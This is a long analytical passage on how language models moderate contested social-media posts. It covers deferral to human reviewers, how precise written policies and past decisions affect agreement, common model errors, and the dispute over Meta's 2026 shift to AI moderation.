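For GPT-4o-mini on the English texts, the best method based on answer probabilities alone sent 331 posts to reviewers, at a reported cost of $132, while the combined method sent 148, at $38. Accepting all of the model's decisions without review would have cost $127. The reported costs imply that both methods caught about 100 of the 150 errors, so the combined method caught nearly as many with fewer than half the reviews.

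The cost savings are much less certain, because the formula seems to count part of the benefit twice. It counts each error that a reviewer catches as a gain, and the study then compares the total with a baseline that already includes the cost of that error. If a caught error costs only the price of its review, the same figures give about $123 for the combined method and $219 for the simpler one. Deferral would then have saved almost nothing compared with accepting every GPT-4o-mini decision.

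The assumed prices explain why, since a review cost 64% as much as an undetected error and so was worthwhile only on posts where the model was wrong at least 64% of the time. The contested posts in the earlier example, which had a 40% error rate, would not be worth reviewing at that price. The researchers had also tuned the deferral threshold to their own formula, so a corrected threshold might do better. For two of the nine models, the combined method cost more on the videos than trusting the model alone, even by the reported figures.

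Bachar and colleagues left out step-by-step reasoning because it inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration. Ni and colleagues found a benefit from such reasoning, but the two results don't conflict, because Ni's team asked models to predict votes and Bachar's team asked them to judge posts.

The test also assumes that a reviewer always gives the reference label. It therefore measures how well deferral catches mistakes when there is an agreed answer, but provides little evidence about posts on which reviewers would disagree.

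Another approach is to look for unstable decisions. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a system that sends a post to review if the model would act differently on a plain-English version and a version that mixes languages. This could catch errors caused by a post's language, such as the one involving the Scots insult in the earlier example, but it would miss a joke that people disagree about if the model gives every version the same verdict.

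All of these schemes depend on reviewers, whose time is limited. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that much of the research assumes that each review has a fixed cost and gives an immediate answer, whereas real posts wait in a queue. Reviewers also see only the posts the system selects, so their labels are a biased sample for further training. If the model confidently misjudges a kind of joke, those jokes may never reach a reviewer, and the platform will then have no labels to correct the mistake.

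## Whether a more precise written policy settles borderline cases

Soft labels, calibrated confidence and deferral all take disagreement among people as given. A more optimistic view is that people and models often disagree because the rule is vague, so a platform would gain more from rewriting its policy than from retraining its model. If one extra sentence settled whether the wedding joke counts as an "attack", even small panels would nearly always agree, and their labels would be sound training data.

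If a more precise written policy settles borderline cases, annotators with detailed rules should agree much more often, and models given those rules should make fewer mistakes. There is some evidence for both, but it is weakest for the posts that are hardest to moderate.

### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, as they would in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one written standard whether or not they agree with it.

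If annotators are asked for their own opinions, their disagreement may reflect real differences between people. But if they are asked to enforce a rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the platform should find out which. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets don't specify which task annotators should do, so the labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard.

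Sixty annotators were randomly divided into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

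Detailed guidelines made a very large difference, but a short definition made none. The annotators with the short definition also disagreed about much the same tweets as those giving their personal views, so they probably relied on their own opinions. The labels in a dataset whose annotators had only a sentence or two of guidance may therefore reflect personal opinion, even if the question was worded as a request to apply a rule.

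The researchers did not select the tweets for difficulty, so the experiment can't show how well guidelines work on borderline posts, where the remaining disagreement could be concentrated. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no guidelines cover every case, that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that annotators' biases can persist under explicit instructions.

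### More detail in the prompt

ModerationBench allows a similar test on models. Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy they put in the prompt. Every prompt had short definitions of the labels, about 240 words in total. Some also had Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for the policy in about 1,600 words. Others added about 1,200 words of detailed rules and exceptions, such as one that allows crude language about a situation or an object if it doesn't attack a person. The fullest prompts had the definitions, the guidelines and the detailed rules.

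The researchers tested twelve general models on four sets of 1,000 posts. The first two were the random posts and the near-line posts described earlier. The third contained posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine categories such as nudity, threats and rudeness. The last came from accounts of news outlets, universities and other verified organisations, and contained no violations.

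On the random posts, adding detailed rules raised F1 for every model, by up to 25%, and roughly halved the number of flags. The community guidelines helped only some models. Models given only the label definitions flagged many more posts than the human annotators did, so the rules helped mainly by showing the models what not to flag. Even so, for the two models the researchers examined most closely, at least 95% of random posts got the same verdict at every level of policy detail.

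These are the F1 scores with the full policy. The last row, calculated from the violation rates, is for a program that flags every post.

| System | Random posts | Posts Bluesky had labelled | Near-line posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's own system | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |
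| Flagging everything | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

None of these systems flagged any of the organisations' posts. Bluesky's zero on near-line posts was guaranteed, because the researchers chose only posts that Bluesky had not acted on. The scores of 0.92 are only slightly higher than a system would get by flagging every post, because the annotators judged 83.7% of the posts in that set to be violations.

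#### What 0.60 means for a thousand posts

On the 1,000 random posts, Gemini caught about 18 of the 27 violations and flagged about 15 permitted posts, so nearly half of its 33 flags were mistakes.

The estimates are rough because there were so few violations. If Gemini caught 18 of 27, the share it would catch in a much larger sample could plausibly be between 48% and 81%. The study is also inconsistent about the number of violations. An appendix gives a rate of 2.4%, and the published recall figures fit 24 violations better than 27. If there were 24, Gemini caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 13.

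Gemini's higher F1 on near-line posts partly reflects their larger share of violations, and a formula shows how much. Let v be the share of posts that break the policy, r the share of violations that a model catches, and f the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags. Then

F1 = 2vr / (v + vr + (1 − v)f).

The table shows what happens to F1 if Gemini's error rates stay the same and only the share of violations changes.

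| Gemini's error rates | F1 if 2.7% of posts violate | F1 if 34.6% of posts violate |
|---|---|---|
| As on random posts (catches 67%, wrongly flags 1.5%) | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| As on near-line posts (catches 87%, wrongly flags 11%) | 0.29 | 0.83 |

If Gemini treated all Bluesky posts as it treated the borderline ones, it would catch more violations, but about four in five of its flags would be wrong. F1 is therefore useful for comparing two systems on the same posts, but not for comparing one system's results on two sets of posts with different violation rates.

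#### Whose labels these are

Two of the researchers independently labelled every post to create the reference labels, and settled disagreements through discussion or a third colleague's decision. No professional moderators took part, which the study lists as a limitation.

The two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they eventually counted as violations. They disagreed on 120 of the near-line posts. If each annotator flagged about as many posts as were finally labeled violations, their kappa was about 0.41 on the random posts and 0.73 on the near-line ones, compared with 0.81 for the whole benchmark.

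Gemini disagreed with the final labels on about 24 random posts and 120 near-line posts, which is about as often as the two annotators first disagreed with each other. Its errors therefore seem less serious, but the comparison is approximate because Gemini's verdicts were compared with labels that the annotators had already discussed.

Written rules do not appear to settle every borderline case. Annotators worked from Bluesky's definitions and, after a trial on 100 posts, wrote their own rules for difficult cases such as artistic nudity and political criticism. They still disagreed about 12% of the borderline posts, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats.

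The rules in the prompts were least detailed for those same categories. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' internal rules, so Majumdar and colleagues had a language model write substitutes from the documentation of Hive, a commercial classifier that Bluesky uses for images. This produced long lists of what counts as nudity or gore. The prompts had only short notes on rudeness, intolerance and threats, which Bluesky leaves to human moderators. The experiment therefore shows that detail helps, but it hardly tests how far detailed rules could settle disagreements over content such as an insulting joke.

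### Models that read the rules differently

A better policy helps only if the model uses it. On the random posts, Llama Guard scored 0.14 with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, a general model, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Tuning Llama Guard on a fixed set of categories seems to have made it harder to steer with a different policy.

Even Shieldstral, which is meant to follow the policy in its prompt, scored only 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its base model. It flagged 34% of the random posts. The researchers had it score each post separately for ten kinds of harm and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5, so a higher threshold might have helped.

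General models can also interpret the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to quote the rules that supported their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had labelled. Neither model ever quoted 40% of the policy's 177 rules. The two models tended to quote the same rules when they chose the same label (rank correlation 0.82), but less so when they chose different labels (0.58).

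One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma classified it as a threat, quoting the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen classified it as acceptable, quoting the exception for provocative political opinions. Both rules were in the prompt, but the policy did not specify which should prevail. Adding exceptions to a policy can settle some cases, but people and models can still disagree about where each exception applies.

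Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute. They could choose either model, both or neither. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other acceptable, the researchers gave the same answer in only 40% of cases.

The quotations are weaker evidence about how the models reached their verdicts. The models gave them afterwards, in reply to a second question, so they may be justifications for decisions made on other grounds.

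### Rules and past decisions

Courts often make a vague law more precise by following earlier rulings. A platform could similarly show a model how it decided comparable posts. For the wedding joke, a few past decisions on jokes about stinginess might help more than another definition of "attack".

Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed rules with ten examples of each kind of violation and ten acceptable posts. The examples worked best when they were typical of their category. With typical examples, Gemini had an F1 of 0.59 on the random posts, almost the same as with the full written policy, but at 2.7 times the cost. Most of the open models did worse with examples than with rules.

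Choosing the examples that most resembled the new post, instead of typical ones, raised the share of acceptable random posts that were wrongly flagged from 13.6% to 28.7%, averaged over ten models. A likely reason is that the prompt always contained ten similar violations from each category, even if the new post was harmless. With so many similar posts labeled as violations, a model could easily label the new post as one too.

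*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) found past decisions more useful. It tested Jev and Laya, two models that choose from a list of answers without writing any text. The models had to name the exact rule a post broke or answer that it broke none. The researchers kept the full list of rules in the prompt and added the five most similar past cases, including acceptable ones. These are the shares of exactly correct answers.

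| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Past cases helped Jev on all three tests, but Laya improved much less on Facebook's policy and hardly changed on Reddit. Half the comments in the Reddit tests broke no rule, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 50% of the time. With the rules alone, Jev scored slightly below that on the wider set. For comparison, Mazzoni and Failla quote 57.7% as the best published result for GPT-5.2. Applying a community's written rules as its moderators do is evidently still hard even for much larger models.

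The same method improved Jev's results on a text version of ModerationBench, raising F1 from 0.73 to 0.79. Similar examples gave poor results in the original study, but those examples were Bluesky's past decisions, and the study's annotators disagreed with about one in six of them. Jev's examples came from other posts in the benchmark and had the researchers' own labels, so they reflected the standard used to test it.

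Precedents therefore help most when the earlier decisions were consistent. If the last joke about stinginess was decided by a two-to-one vote, the model will apply that result to the next one, even though the vote could easily have gone the other way. Mazzoni and Failla also warn that past cases can reproduce old biases.

### Texts that divide both people and models

If vagueness causes disagreement, people and models should have trouble with the same texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), using text-classification tasks from 14 political-science studies. The tasks included finding attacks on an opponent in campaign messages and deciding whether United Nations speeches presented climate change as a security threat.

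For each task, the three researchers independently labelled 100 random texts using a codebook, a set of written instructions. They did not discuss difficult cases. Thirteen language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks.

Agreement among the researchers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87 for attacks on opponents but −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive language in parliamentary speeches. In some speeches, for example, it was unclear whether polite praise for a colleague counted as emotive.

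The models also agreed less with the researchers on the tasks where people agreed less. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha among the researchers was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had an alpha between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

The researchers then set aside one person's labels at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two people agreed. On the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched the third person's label about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

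Part of this fall is unavoidable. When three people choose between two labels and the first two disagree, the third person's label is always the majority label. The 66% is therefore the rate at which models matched a 2–1 vote, and it is not far below the rough limit of 69% calculated earlier for such votes. It gives little reason to think the models performed unusually badly on contested texts.

#### Disagreement between models as a warning

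The models also disagreed with each other more often on texts that divided the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that chose "yes". This is zero when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they split.

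For comparison, a split of 11 models to 2 gives 0.26. So even on texts that divided people two to one, a large majority of the models usually gave the same answer. Disagreement between models can help a platform find contested posts, but it would be a poor estimate of how many people object.

A small check with specialists supports treating disagreement among models as a warning. For two of the tasks, the researchers selected the ten texts on which models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Political scientists with relevant expertise agreed with each other on 93% of judgements in the first group and 60% in the second. Only five specialists took part, and because the texts came from the two extremes, the signal would probably be weaker on ordinary posts.

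Running one model repeatedly was less dependable. Over ten runs, gpt-oss-20b changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts the researchers disagreed on and 11% of those they agreed on. Two Gemma models almost never changed their answers on either kind of text.

These results give some support to Qwen3Guard's method of labelling content "controversial" when two models disagree. But that method used two closely related models, while this test used thirteen from several companies. Even models from different companies can overlook the same issue, and they would then agree about content that people dispute.

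#### Rewriting one codebook

Nakamura and colleagues also tested directly whether a more precise codebook would help. They chose a task on which they had agreed poorly, deciding whether advice to American presidents during Cold War crises was mainly about an opponent's politics or its military. They rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and guidance for texts that mixed the two subjects. Then they and the models labelled the same 100 texts again.

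With the new codebook, agreement among the researchers rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers. But two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse, perhaps because longer instructions are harder for weak models to follow.

The improvement among the researchers probably overstates the effect of the new wording. They wrote it themselves after working through the same texts, so they may have shared an understanding that the wording did not state. A test with crowdworkers avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned each person to one version. On 20 of the texts, disagreement among workers fell from 0.42 to 0.29, which is like moving from a 70–30 split to about 83–17. The workers also matched the researchers more often, 66% of the time instead of 60%, but that difference could easily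 be due to chance.

This suggests that clearer rules reduce disagreement, but the evidence comes from one task that began with an unusually poor codebook. Detailed instructions don't always produce such agreement. When the researchers used another team's published instructions for finding nostalgia in political texts, their alpha was 0.55, almost the same as the original coders' 0.56.

None of the study's tasks involved moderation, and the main human coders also wrote the study. Similar rates of agreement don't prove that people and models understand the texts in the same way. But the study makes it harder to assume the model is wrong whenever it differs from one human label.

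The researchers propose that developers run several models on a sample, have people review the texts on which the models disagree, and revise the codebook until clearer wording no longer helps. OpenAI's 2023 procedure also used disagreements to improve a policy, but it compared a model with an expert, who had to label every example first. Comparing models with each other lets the expert concentrate on the doubtful cases.

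### Consistency at the price of validity

A rule can be easy to apply consistently and still be a bad rule. Social scientists call a measure reliable if different people get the same result with it, and valid if it captures what they meant to measure. Nakamura and colleagues point out that counting a keyword is repeatable but often misses the concept being measured. Judging each text as a whole may capture the concept better, but it leaves more room for disagreement.

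A more precise policy can increase agreement while making moderation worse. Suppose a platform replaced its ban on attacks with a rule to remove every post that contains the word "vermin". People and models would agree almost perfectly on which posts to remove. But the platform would remove the post about the abuse on the number 14 bus, whose writer was reporting an attack, and leave up any insult that didn't use the word.

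Real policies are rarely that crude, but a platform faces the same trade-off when it leaves out whatever is hard to judge. CoPE's policies, for example, achieve consistency partly by excluding questions about a writer's intentions. That makes them easier to enforce, but intention may be what distinguishes a cousin's teasing from a stranger's contempt.

More precise rules do not always reduce validity. With the rewritten Cold War codebook, the three researchers disagreed with the original study's annotators about as often as with each other, so the clearer rules had not noticeably changed what they were measuring.

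Validity is harder to check in moderation because the policy itself defines what counts as a violation. A platform may reasonably prefer a somewhat arbitrary line that users can predict over a better standard that nobody applies consistently. To judge whether the line is in the right place, the platform has to look beyond agreement with the policy, for example at whether the people the rule is supposed to protect still face the abuse it was meant to stop.

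Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when several readings of a text remain defensible, instead of forcing every text into a category. If 20 of 1,000 posts clearly break a rule and another 30 could reasonably go either way, the violation rate is between 2% and 5%. Statistics about harmful content would then reflect this ambiguity, but the platform would still have to decide what to do with the 30 posts.

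Writing a rule down at least makes the choice visible. Röttger and colleagues argue that explicit guidelines let people examine and challenge the view that a dataset enforces, but warn that drafting them can exclude minority opinions if marginalised people are not involved. If a policy expressly allowed jokes about stingy nations, every annotator and every capable model would probably give the wedding joke the same verdict. Ruritanians who found it demeaning would still object, and they would have to complain to the people who wrote the policy.

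## The errors that remain, and what platforms report

Even when a rule clearly defines what a platform wants to remove, a moderator model can misread a post. Better training or a better prompt can prevent some of these errors, but others will persist as long as the model sees only the text of the post.

In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) produced an early catalogue of such errors. They had GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, apply the rules of 95 Reddit communities to old comments. For each community, they aimed to sample 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that had stayed up. In the median community, the model caught 40% of the removed comments, and 83% of its flags were correct. Those scores are out of date, but newer models still make several of the same kinds of error.

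### Words that look like violations

Slurs, swear words and the names of groups often appear in violating posts, so a model can get many training examples right by reacting to the words alone. In a Reddit community for sharing adult images, 68% of GPT-3.5's errors were wrongful flags, compared with 13% of its errors across all the communities. Kumar and colleagues found that the model often lacked context or flagged sexual content that the community allowed.

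Newer models do something similar with political vocabulary. GPT-5.2 did so on the German comments about border control, and narrower questions in the prompt didn't fix the problem. CoPE's contradictory policies address it more directly, because a word is no longer a reliable clue if half the policies allow it. However, the researchers did not measure that effect separately.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder version of the same problem. Suppose 90 of every 100 posts containing a certain slur use it to attack someone, and the other ten come from members of the group who use it about themselves. If the text doesn't reveal which posts are attacks, a model that flags all 100 is right 90% of the time. Both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on labels would push the model towards flagging every post, although the ten self-references would be wrongly flagged. An exception for reclaimed slurs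 in the policy won't help unless the model has some evidence of who is speaking, such as the account's biography.

Quoted abuse should be easier, because the evidence is usually in the post. In the post about the number 14 bus, for example, the writer is plainly reporting that someone called their mother "vermin". The leading models in the Bluesky benchmark flagged none of 1,000 posts from news outlets and other verified organisations, which is encouraging, but those posts weren't chosen for containing quoted abuse. The training experiments described so far don't separately report errors on quoted abuse or reclaimed slurs.

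### Hostility without hostile words

The wedding joke poses the opposite problem, since none of its words suggest an attack. Kumar and colleagues also tested several models on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, and found that the models often missed implied toxicity. GPT-3.5 was 73% accurate, and larger models did hardly any better. Some of the later models that Lu and colleagues tested also did poorly on sarcasm.

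Lu, Ji and colleagues found that training on examples of sarcasm doesn't necessarily carry over to other kinds of post. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, still lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things language models struggle with.

A platform could catch more implied hostility by lowering its threshold, but it would then also remove more friendly swearing.

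### Knowledge that the post doesn't contain

GPT-3.5's results varied widely between communities. Kumar and colleagues examined three of them more closely.

| Community | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 81% | 95% | 68% |
| r/IAmA | 64% | 84% | 37% |
| r/askscience | 38% | 87% | 11% |

The figures for r/askscience don't fit a sample in which moderators had removed half the comments, because that precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 55%. Whatever the explanation, the model caught only about one removed comment in nine. Moderators of this community often need outside knowledge to judge an answer, and a wrong answer about physics can look acceptable to someone who lacks that knowledge. Recall stayed at 11% when the model was asked to think step by step or when Reddit's general rules were added to the prompt.

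More training on the text alone won't reliably supply such knowledge, though adding past decisions to the prompt can help, as it did for Jev on Reddit comments.

Dialects and less widely used languages pose a different problem, because the post contains the meaning but the model may not recover it. One mistranslated word can reverse a comment. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that during Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner!!" into "Flávio future president!!". No moderator had judged the comment, but one that relied on such a translation would be judging something the user never wrote.

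Training can narrow this gap. In the meme experiments by Kmainasi and colleagues, reinforcement learning helped more on Arabic propaganda than on English hate, but the Arabic score remained much lower. The two tasks were different, so language may not explain the whole gap.

### Verdicts that depend on the model

A user may also get a different verdict because the platform has changed its model. Kumar and colleagues gave the same comments and prompts to two releases of GPT-3.5, from March and June 2023. Median precision rose from 75% to 83%, while median recall fell from 63% to 40%. If moderators had removed half the comments, those figures would mean the March release flagged about 42% of all comments and the June release about 24%. The researchers could not explain the change.

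Newer models also disagree with each other, as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did on split-vote tweets, and Gemma and Qwen did on the Bluesky post about punching Nazis.

Reinforcement learning can make one model's answers to the same post more consistent, as it did in Meta's experiments, but it doesn't make models from different companies agree. A platform that switches suppliers or accepts an update may therefore change its enforcement without changing its policy. It can check for this by running every new version on a fixed set of borderline posts before deployment. The overall error rate may not show the change, because an increase in wrongful removals can cancel out a decrease in missed violations.

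### Meta's rollout and its critics

Meta is making the largest public change of this kind. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) provides a baseline from before the main rollout. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

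Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years, once the systems consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside companies for enforcement. It reported that in early tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. One system recognised a hijacked account from a login at a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which a person might have dismissed on its own.

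Most of these results concern questions of fact, such as whether an account really belongs to a celebrity, and reviewers with the relevant evidence would seldom disagree. The announcement includes no results for hateful conduct or harassment, where reviewers are more likely to disagree. It also doesn't describe how Meta trained the systems, so we can't attribute the results to instruction tuning, RLHF or reinforcement learning on labels.

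By June, Meta had replaced human reviewers with language models for about half of review requests, Wallace writes, citing the Financial Times. In some categories, it aimed to automate at least 90% of them by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

Employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account in November 2026, which *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises. They said the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that it had become harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. Meta replied that the 13% and 10% figures were averages from its latest tests, and that people could appeal.

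The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May and had considered reducing many teams by as much as 60%, although it cancelled a planned second round. This is separate evidence for the shrinking teams that employees described, but the article doesn't measure how well the AI moderates.

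Some of the best-known failures of autumn 2026 don't settle the matter either. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a day of action. The company first blamed an unusually high rate of activity, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. It also blamed technical errors for the problems that Lula's campaign had reported, but Brazil's electoral prosecutors were unconvinced because the errors had varied by candidate. If Meta's explanations are right, neither case involved a model misjudging a borderline post.

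### How both accounts can be true

Meta's average and its employees' complaints are consistent with each other. In an invented example, human reviewers and an AI system each decide the same 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are contested.

| | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 clear posts | 630 (7%) | 400 (4.4%) |
| 1,000 contested posts | 370 (37%) | 470 (47%) |
| All 10,000 posts | 1,000 (10%) | 870 (8.7%) |

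The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 27% more on contested posts. Because clear posts outnumber contested ones nine to one, the overall error rate can stay the same when accuracy improves by one percentage point on clear posts and falls by nine points on contested ones. The share of all mistakes that involve contested posts rises from 37% to 54%. An employee who handles complaints mostly sees the mistakes, so they would reasonably conclude that the system had become worse at nuance.

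The reverse could also be true, with the AI doing better on contested posts. A system that always returned the majority view would probably look better there than individual reviewers, even if it didn't understand the posts any better. On a post that splits reviewers 60–40, two randomly chosen reviewers disagree 48% of the time. The majority verdict disagrees with a random reviewer only 40% of the time, which is 17% fewer mistakes if each disagreement counts as one.

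The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the system makes. If each decision is 13% less likely to be wrong but the system makes 15% more decisions, the total stays about the same. Conversely, Social Media Today said of Meta's 2025 figures that a company removing far less content will make fewer mistakes.

Mistakes may also have become harder to correct. Suppose the old process made 100 mistakes and users got half of them reversed, leaving 50. If the new process made 87 mistakes and users got only 35% reversed, about 57 would remain. Users would have to get at least 43% reversed for the new process to do as well as the old one. Employees who say that users can no longer reach anyone are describing a problem with getting mistakes reversed, which a test of initial verdicts doesn't measure.

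Finally, the result depends on which labels count as correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a sensible way to judge how well a system applies a policy, but those reviewers may disagree, and a single reference label would hide their disagreement.

Labels can also shift over time. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how reviewers labelled the samples, and there was no sign that users had begun posting more nudity. A change of that size in the reference labels could easily outweigh a 13% difference between people and a model.

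### Figures that would settle the dispute

The most useful figure would be the error rate at each level of human agreement. Meta could take a random sample of posts, get a verdict on each from an ordinary reviewer and from the AI, and have five experienced reviewers judge each post independently without seeing either verdict. It could then report error rates separately for unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 posts, and for each language.

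Meta could feasibly run such a study. To detect a ten-point difference in error rates on contested posts, it would need roughly 400 of them. If one post in ten is contested, that means sampling about 4,000 posts and collecting five expert judgements on each. The total of 20,000 judgements is less than 1% of what Facebook's reviewers handled in a day in 2018. The results for posts that split the experts 3–2 would need careful reading, since five people can't firmly establish the majority view, but they would at least show whether the AI and the reviewers err on different posts.

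Appeals and reversals would be a second kind of evidence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has a section on appeals and restored posts for hateful conduct, but these figures are hard to interpret on their own because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do a tenth of the other users, which makes 50 + 90 = 140 appeals. If the reviewers are always right, they restore 50 posts. That is 36% of appeals but only 5% of removals, when the true error rate is 10%. If a more complicated process then halves the appeals from both groups, reviewers restore only 25 posts, although the moderation is no better.

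The reversal rate also depends on who decides the appeal. A model similar to the first could repeat its errors, which would keep the rate low even if the original decisions were wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Meta says that people make the final decision when users appeal a disabled account. Both claims could be true if users have to get past an automated system before a person sees their case. Meta's statement is about disabled accounts, so it doesn't guarantee that a person will reconsider the removal of a single joke.

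Meta could avoid these problems by having people re-examine a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed, and a sample of posts that the system left up. It could then report how many decisions the reviewers reversed, how long corrections took, and whether a person or a model had made each original decision.

Human labels will be especially important because Meta also plans to use AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content. If the enforcing and measuring systems miss the same implied insults, those insults will stay up and go uncounted in the statistics.

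### Outside scrutiny

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board announced research into how companies can use language models for moderation while respecting human rights. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to examine evidence that outside researchers can't. It asked for public comments on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how well they handle less widely used languages, when to send cases to people, and how to test and audit the models.

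When Meta announced its plans in March, the board welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. It also warned of bias and invented information, questioned whether the system could protect human rights in a crisis, and called for independent oversight and more data on performance. The inquiry will produce guidance for the whole industry, but not a public audit of Meta's error rates. Its value for this dispute will depend partly on how much of the confidential evidence the board can publish.

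In one response, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the advocacy group CyberWell says posts need to be interpreted in context and criticises inconsistent enforcement against accounts that repeatedly spread hateful content to large audiences. An average over posts would also hide that problem, because it counts a wrong decision about a post with a million viewers the same as one about a post with ten.

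The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, has focused on accountability. In 2020, when many platforms automated their moderation during the pandemic, it argued that the change should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026) accept in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the change was not temporary. In the second part of the series, they argue that accountability has to keep pace with automation, starting with leaked Meta documents about errors made by the company's software for detecting terrorist content.

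That argument applies especially to posts on which people disagree. A lower error rate is a good reason to automate decisions about stolen passwords and fake shops. But experienced reviewers might still split three to two on the wedding joke after reading the policy, and no accuracy score could establish that removing it was correct. In a useful appeal, the platform would tell the writer which rule it had applied and let him supply the missing context, for example that he is the groom's Ruritanian cousin.
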